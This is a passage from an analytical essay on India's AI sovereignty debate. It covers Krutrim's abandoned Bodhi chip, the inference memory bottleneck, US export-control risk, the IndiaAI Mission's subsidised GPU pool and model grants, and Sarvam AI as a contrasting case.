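Aggarwal thought Krutrim had an advantage over Nvidia because it would be its own first customer, running "our own AI, on our own cloud, on our own chip". It could sell to others later. This solves one problem for a new chip designer, persuading customers to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's CUDA. But most of the cost of designing a chip is the same however many the company makes. If a design costs $100 million, an illustrative figure, and Krutrim needs 10,000 chips, the design adds $10,000 to the manufacturing cost of each one. At a million chips, it adds $100. The plan therefore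 relied on Krutrim's models attracting many users, which they never did.

### Inference and the memory bottleneck

Starting with inference made technical sense, because an inference chip can be good at its job without matching Nvidia in raw arithmetic. To generate one token, a chip has to read essentially every parameter of an ordinary model from memory. Krutrim-2's 12 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the reading takes

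24 × 10⁹ / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.007 seconds

The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 24 billion in all. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this takes 0.000024 seconds, about 300 times less than moving the data. For a single user, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Moving the data also uses much more energy than the calculation.

Cloud companies reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. This helps a great deal, but the chip must still store and read a separate record of each conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

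Untether AI, a Toronto company that Krutrim named as a partner, addressed the problem through the layout of its chips. Its "at-memory" design places hundreds of small processors beside small banks of fast memory on the same piece of silicon. Each processor works on the parameters stored next to it, so the data travels a much shorter distance than it would from a separate memory chip. Fast on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, which limits capacity. Untether's second-generation chip had about 238 megabytes, so Krutrim-2 would need around 50 such chips even at one byte per parameter. The chip could also use ordinary external memory, but that would bring back the original bottleneck. The design therefore suited small models, such as those that recognise objects in camera images, better than the large language models that Bodhi was supposed to run.

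### How Indian Bodhi 1 would have been

Aggarwal said Krutrim would use a foundry in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and would gladly switch if somebody built a cutting-edge one in India. TrendForce, citing the website Wccftech, named Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as the likely candidates. It also described Krutrim's chip as based on technology from Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. The table traces Bodhi 1's production on those assumptions and lists the usual suppliers for steps that Krutrim did not specify.

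| Step | Likely supplier | Indian? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for processor technology | Arm (Britain) | No |
| Design of the chip | Krutrim in Bengaluru, with help from Untether AI (Canada) | Largely |
| Software used to design it | Synopsys or Cadence (United States) | No |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) or Samsung (South Korea) | No |
| External memory | SK Hynix or Samsung (South Korea), or Micron (United States) | No |
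| Packaging the silicon and memory together | The foundry or an Asian contractor | Probably not |
| Software to run models on the chip | Krutrim, perhaps using Untether's tools | Partly |

Owning the design would have freed Krutrim from Nvidia's prices and waiting lists, but not from the US government, which claims authority over many advanced chips made with American tools, wherever the factory is. The Chinese company Huawei designed its own processors and had TSMC make them, but TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020 after Washington extended its export rules. Huawei could turn to a less advanced Chinese foundry, and by 2024 it was reportedly telling customers that its newest AI chip was comparable to the H100. India had no foundry that could serve as a similar fallback for Bodhi.

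The United States has treated India far better than Huawei, so the comparison shows only what could happen. But Aggarwal's argument for Indian chips is about this kind of risk. A chip designed by Krutrim and made by TSMC would give India a second supplier, which would help if Nvidia ran short of stock or favoured other customers. If the US government cut off supply, both sources could stop at once.

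### From testing to a pause

At the early 2025 event where Aggarwal warned of an embargo, Krutrim announced that it was testing Bodhi for inference and planned to use it for training by 2027–28. It did not give the chip's speed or power consumption, or name its foundry. Long before a chip is manufactured, designers test it in simulation and on reprogrammable hardware that imitates it. Aggarwal had said the previous year that talks with foundries were not yet final, so Krutrim was more likely testing a design than a finished chip.

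Krutrim's partner, Untether AI, closed in June 2025, when the American chip company AMD hired much of its engineering team. Untether stopped supplying and supporting its chips and software. Krutrim could still have continued with its own design or found another partner, but the closure is a good example of the risk of depending on a supplier, even when no government is involved.

Sambit Sahu, a co-founder of Bodhi Computing, left Krutrim, and so did Rajesh Jayaram, a hardware architect who had joined after more than two decades at Intel and stayed about a year. Outlook Business reported that by January 2026 the chip was behind schedule because much of the team had quit.

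Krutrim says its "pause on chip design initiatives" was part of a realignment in late 2025 that moved money and staff to the cloud. Sil's sources say the chip division was effectively dismantled and most of the people from Bodhi Computing are gone. Both accounts can be true, since Krutrim may intend to resume chip design even after losing the people who could do it. It still had a director of silicon strategy in May 2026.

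### The cloud business in 2026

Krutrim presented its new strategy in May 2026 along with its annual results. Revenue for the financial year to March 2026 tripled to about Rs 300 crore, and the company made its first annual profit, with an after-tax margin of over 10%. It claimed more than 25 large enterprise customers, including banks and telecoms operators, and said that customers outside the Ola group had taken most of its GPU capacity.

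How much of the revenue came from outside the group is unclear without a breakdown by customer. Sil reported that Ola companies provided almost 90% of Krutrim's Rs 101.7 crore in the previous year, which leaves about Rs 10 crore from everyone else. If Ola companies spent the same amount again, outside customers must have paid over Rs 200 crore in 2025–26. If Ola companies still provided 90%, the outside figure would be only Rs 30 crore, and Krutrim would be mostly an internal department of Ola rather than a real business. In January 2026, Outlook Business found no significant external customers, and by May Krutrim had not named any of the new ones. Some may have signed up late in the financial year and brought in little revenue before it ended.

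The profit was also small compared with Aggarwal's original plans. Ten per cent of Rs 300 crore is Rs 30 crore, or roughly $3 million, while Krutrim had reportedly been burning $4 million to $5 million a month. Part of the improvement must have come from having fewer employees. Sil's sources put the number at more than 550 in August 2025 and 150 to 160 in March 2026.

Krutrim said it no longer needed outside funding, even from its founder, on whom it had relied heavily until then. According to Vardhan's *Ola Electric promoter pledges 2.43% stake to secure debt for Krutrim*, Ola Electric's promoter, the controlling shareholder, had pledged 10.71 crore shares to lenders to raise money for Krutrim's data centre. Those shares were worth about Rs 604 crore at the March 2025 price of Rs 56.40 given by Shah, but only Rs 392 crore at the early May 2026 price.

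Krutrim continued to cut jobs after the announcement, laying off another 20 to 25 people in product and engineering in July 2026, according to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026). It had already cut sales and business operations staff that year. The company did not confirm the number and said it regularly reviews its structure as it grows. Cutting sales staff is surprising for a company that needs new enterprise customers, though a business with 25 large accounts may not need many salespeople.

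These changes can be seen as Krutrim finding its focus. It was trying to compete with OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft at once with a small fraction of their money. One former executive told Outlook Business that Aggarwal wanted in six months what Amazon's cloud had taken about 25 years to build. Renting out GPUs is a simpler business with demonstrable demand, and it gives India a domestically owned cloud. Sil sees a retreat, in which Krutrim has given up the more valuable parts of AI and now competes with much larger cloud companies. A founder who had used Krutrim's service told Sil that customers had little reason to choose it except to save money early on.

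The change looks sensible as a business decision, but it is much harder to reconcile with Aggarwal's case for owning the whole stack, because it increases the dependence that Bodhi was meant to reduce. Krutrim could have adapted its own models to its own chip, but outside customers mostly want hardware that already runs their software, which usually means Nvidia's. Each new customer is therefore likely to add to Krutrim's orders from Nvidia. If the United States brings back a quota, Krutrim will have more to lose than it did in 2025, and it will need a new chip team before it can resume work on an alternative.

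## The IndiaAI Mission and the choice between ownership and access

Many people who reject Aggarwal's conclusion share his worry that India depends too heavily on foreign AI. But a country can reduce its dependence without owning every layer of the stack. It can buy from several suppliers, keep copies of models it can run itself, or make itself useful to the countries that supply it. Krutrim's retreat doesn't show which course is best, because a richer or more patient company might have got further with the same plan.

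### Three ways to depend less

Aggarwal would rely on a single private company to build the models, the cloud and the chips. Such a company can design them to fit together without waiting for a ministry, but the country's position then depends on that company's finances. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission instead subsidises many developers' access to chips that private companies own. Singh and Sengupta recommend a third approach, managed interdependence, in which a country controls the few layers that matter most to it and finds several suppliers for the rest.

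How much several suppliers help depends on what goes wrong. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of failing in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a shortage or a bankruptcy. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of an American export ban that stops all of them at once. A buyer with one supplier loses access with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

and a buyer with two loses it with probability

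0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² ≈ 6%.

With these invented numbers, adding suppliers could never bring the risk below 5%. A chip like Bodhi would count as one more supplier.

### How the Mission works

The Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion (a crore is ten million). Its seven parts cover compute, models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups and safe AI. Compute gets 44% of the money and the centre that develops models gets 19% (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*).

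Instead of buying GPUs, the government invites companies to offer theirs at an hourly price and promises to send them customers. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, called this "a relatively capital-light infrastructure model" in an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*. According to NeGD (2025), a government digital agency, the company with the lowest bid for each type of chip joins first, and the others may join if they match its price. In the first round, 19 companies bid and ten qualified, offering 18,693 GPUs. Of these, 14,461 were already installed, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The Mission therefore began largely by giving new users access to existing machines.

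The pool has since grown well past its original target of 10,000 GPUs. It had about 38,000 in February 2026, when the government was planning to add 20,000, and more than 45,000 by June, according to *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a paper from PIB, the government's press office. The members include Jio Platforms, part of Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group, and Tata Communications. They offer chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. This range of suppliers looks like managed interdependence, although all five are American and Nvidia's H100s and H200s made up 77% of the first round.

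Spending has grown much more slowly than the pool. The Mission spent Rs 19 crore in its first financial year, and the government cut the second year's budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). With the Rs 1,000 crore budgeted for 2026–27, the Mission will have used less than a fifth of its five-year total in three years. An earlier proposal would have nearly doubled that total, according to Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer*.

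Weak demand is part of the explanation, since the government pays a subsidy only when somebody uses a chip. By August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which 45,000 chips could supply in under nine days. That total probably excludes the companies building large models, because 4,000 chips running continuously would use that many GPU-hours in just over three months. Still, a senior official admitted in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity to customers abroad. In the next round, for 10,000 GPUs, it will also buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to users as they apply.

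Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, would rather spend the money on data. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without Indian help, while nobody else will collect text and speech in India's many languages. He largely agrees with Aggarwal about language but disagrees sharply about compute. Aggarwal could answer that falling prices only help buyers who are allowed to buy, and that the American quota of 2025 limited quantity. That is a good reason to secure a supply of chips, but a weaker one to subsidise their use by the hour.

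### What an hour of computing costs

The lowest bid for an H100 was around Rs 140 an hour. The government pays 40% of the cost for eligible users, so a start-up that qualifies pays about Rs 84. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) puts the price elsewhere at more than Rs 200. The table applies these rates to the 58,000 chip-hours estimated earlier for a model like Krutrim-1.

| Price | Per chip-hour | 58,000 chip-hours |
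|---|---|---|
| World price, at PIB's minimum | Rs 200 | Rs 11.6 million |
| Lowest bid | Rs 140 | Rs 8.1 million |
| Lowest bid with 25% subsidy | Rs 105 | Rs 6.1 million |
| Lowest bid with 40% subsidy | Rs 84 | Rs 4.9 million |

Roughly half of the saving comes from the bidding and half from the subsidy. The saving from bidding may not last, since the suppliers asked to sell abroad to stay profitable. Prices also vary more than the official averages suggest. In March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed a machine with eight Nvidia A100s, an older chip, at about Rs 3,176 an hour, or Rs 397 per chip. Even with 40% off, each chip would cost Rs 238 an hour, more than twice the "under ₹100" that PIB had advertised a month earlier.

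Companies building foundation models get different terms, and accounts of them conflict. A person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business that the government covers all of their computing costs (*Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). PIB says it covers up to 25%, partly as grants and partly in return for a share of the company.

### Who builds the models, and where Krutrim was

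The government chose its model builders through an open call for proposals. It received 506 applications and selected 20. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The builders keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). This approach is very different from Aggarwal's single champion. If one builder fails, the government still has 19 others, but each gets only part of the budget.

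Krutrim has no visible part in the IndiaAI Mission. It was not among the ten companies that qualified to supply GPUs in the first round, or the seven that NeGD (2025) listed for the May 2025 round. ANI's report names Sarvam AI, Gnani.AI, BharatGen and Avataar AI as builders that have already launched models, but does not mention Krutrim. It is unclear whether Krutrim applied unsuccessfully or never applied, though it could have been one of the nine bidders that failed to qualify in the first round.

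The Mission made it harder for Krutrim's cloud to compete. Krutrim advertised low prices for GPUs in India, but a start-up that qualified for the Mission could rent an H100 from one of its competitors for Rs 84 an hour. Aggarwal could fairly complain that the government was undercutting the kind of company it should have wanted, though the competitors that benefited were mostly Indian too.

### The government's own chip

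In March 2025 the government said it aimed to develop an Indian GPU within three to five years, according to PIB's *India's AI Revolution* (2025). According to Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch*, C-DAC, a state computing research centre, was planning a 2-nanometre chip for 2030, and one of its officials called the American export limits "a wake-up call". So the government accepts Aggarwal's premise that foreigners can withhold compute, and for chips it has moved close to his conclusion that India should build its own.

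Krishnan shortened the schedule in November 2026. "We should have a GPU chip of our own," he said, estimating that the project would take about 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported that two days later his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the roadmap was still being finalised. Aggarwal had also given himself about two years when he announced Bodhi 1 in 2024. The government starts with some advantages, including C-DAC's own servers and a working "micro-GPU" from researchers at IIT Delhi, according to Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026). But a micro-GPU is far less capable than an H100, and two years looks optimistic.

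Money is less of a problem for the government than it was for Krutrim. In July 2026 it approved Rs 127,500 crore for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its semiconductor programme, twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. That money has to cover factories, materials, packaging and training as well as chip design. India's first commercial chip factory, which Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat, should eventually process 50,000 wafers a month, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). But Tata's plans there start at 28 nanometres, while TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre process. A competitive Indian GPU would therefore be made in a foreign factory, as Bodhi would have been, and the US government could stop it in the same way.

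Krutrim could not find enough buyers, a problem the government could still solve. If it reserved part of each GPU round for an Indian chip and bought five years of use in advance, the designers would have guaranteed sales. One round of 10,000 chips would be too small to spread the design cost, so the government would have to keep buying for several rounds and accept worse chips at first. The present rules instead reward whoever can supply an established chip most cheaply.

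### Sarvam and the four questions

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, is the best test of how far subsidised access can take a company. It has trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in India, using more than 4,000 Nvidia H100s, and plans one with a trillion. The Mission gave it support worth Rs 246.72 crore, according to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). In June 2026 a $300 million funding round valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, and the government was set to take 1–2% of the company in exchange for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. By comparison, Krutrim was valued at $1 billion in 2024.

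PIB calls Sarvam's platform "full-stack" and "sovereign", and says the company developed it end to end within India. As PIB uses the term, the stack runs from computing infrastructure to finished applications but excludes chip design and manufacturing, so it is narrower than Aggarwal's.

Sarvam raises little concern about location, because it trains and runs its models in India. For the agency behind Aadhaar, the national identity system, it will run them on the agency's own premises. Its ownership is also mostly reassuring. Sarvam is an Indian company that keeps the rights to its models, though it has foreign investors and relied on other companies' GPUs for training. It is also working with the state governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu on data centres of 50 and 20 megawatts respectively, which would make it less dependent on the Mission's suppliers.

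Sarvam does well on control too. Its models' weights are stored on Indian servers, and the identity agency could probably keep its copy running even if Sarvam went bankrupt. The Indian government has great influence over Sarvam as a funder, a customer and soon a shareholder. This doesn't threaten sovereignty as defined here, but it may not reassure people who worry about state surveillance.

Sarvam is no better placed than Krutrim to get more chips. It depends on Nvidia, and the trillion-parameter model will require more of Nvidia's chips. With 20 training tokens per parameter and every parameter active, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or almost two and a half years on 4,000 H100s at 40% of full speed. If each token used only a tenth of the parameters, as in many recent large models, the same cluster could finish in about three months. The number of chips needed to run the model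 is harder to reduce. At one byte per parameter, a single copy fills the memory of 13 H100s, and a popular service needs many copies.

Sarvam got further with models than Krutrim did, and it did so without first building a cloud or designing a chip. This is evidence against the strong form of Aggarwal's argument. But Aggarwal could reply that Sarvam has not yet had to work with restricted access to chips. The Mission's pool of 45,000 GPUs is not far below the American quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, although many chips in the pool are less powerful than an H100. Under that quota, Sarvam would have had to compete with every other Indian company for whatever the pool did not use.

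### Applications, niches and foreign data centres

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, argued in 2024 that India should leave building large frontier models to the rich companies of Silicon Valley and concentrate on applications and small models trained on Indian data. He can accept that foreign models serve Indian languages poorly, since the small models are meant to fix that. But he disagrees with Aggarwal about whether buying the large ones is a problem. If several companies sell similar models, the buyer can switch, and most of the benefit goes to whoever uses them well.

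The government has partly sided with Aggarwal. Vaishnaw wants India to be "the application capital of the world", but Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi that after considerable debate a consensus had formed that India also needs its own foundation model, for representation and resilience. The best argument for Aggarwal's position is that even a good application is useless once its supplier suspends the account, as Nayara found with Microsoft's services. Nilekani's side can answer that a downloaded open model is an inexpensive backup. This seems right for a farming advice service, which could tolerate a somewhat worse model for a while. It is less convincing for defence, or if foreign developers stop publishing good models.

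Speakers at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 similarly argued that India should develop niche chip capabilities rather than chase leading-edge manufacturing. An Indian official defended the chip programme on similar grounds in an interview held by LexisNexis, quoting a Tamil saying about not biting off more than you can chew. Foreign governments could still cut India off under this approach, but mutual dependence is meant to discourage them. If American companies can't easily do without Indian design or packaging, Washington has a reason to keep supplying India. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip supply chains, at the summit.

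A niche gives a country leverage only if it is hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML has such a niche, because it is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even so, the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. India has no comparable niche yet. Aggarwal could add that a packaging plant wouldn't give India the computing power to train models during an embargo. But niches are at least affordable, and the design experience gained in them would be useful for developing an Indian accelerator later.

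Critics who say foreign-owned data centres deepen India's dependence are much closer to Aggarwal. PIB lists commitments of Rs 1.5 trillion from Microsoft, Rs 2.9 trillion from Amazon and Rs 1.25 trillion from Google. Together these are more than 50 times the Mission's budget, although they also cover some training and other services. Google's planned hub in Visakhapatnam would draw a gigawatt, while all the data centres in India had a capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts in August 2026. PIB presents this investment as a way of keeping infrastructure "within national jurisdiction". It does place the infrastructure in India, but ownership and much of the practical control remain abroad.

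These critics accept that foreign firms profit from Indian data and can withdraw the compute India uses. But they could be satisfied with Indian-owned data centres full of Nvidia hardware, without India building its own chips or models. Aggarwal's best reply is that the Indian owners would still need new chips from abroad. The 2025 quota is a problem for both sides because it would have exempted approved American companies. Keeping those companies out would have protected Indian control but left India with less compute. It is more sensible to let foreign companies serve ordinary customers while the government keeps its essential services on machines that Indians own and run. The Mission has made a start on this with a separate, secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses.
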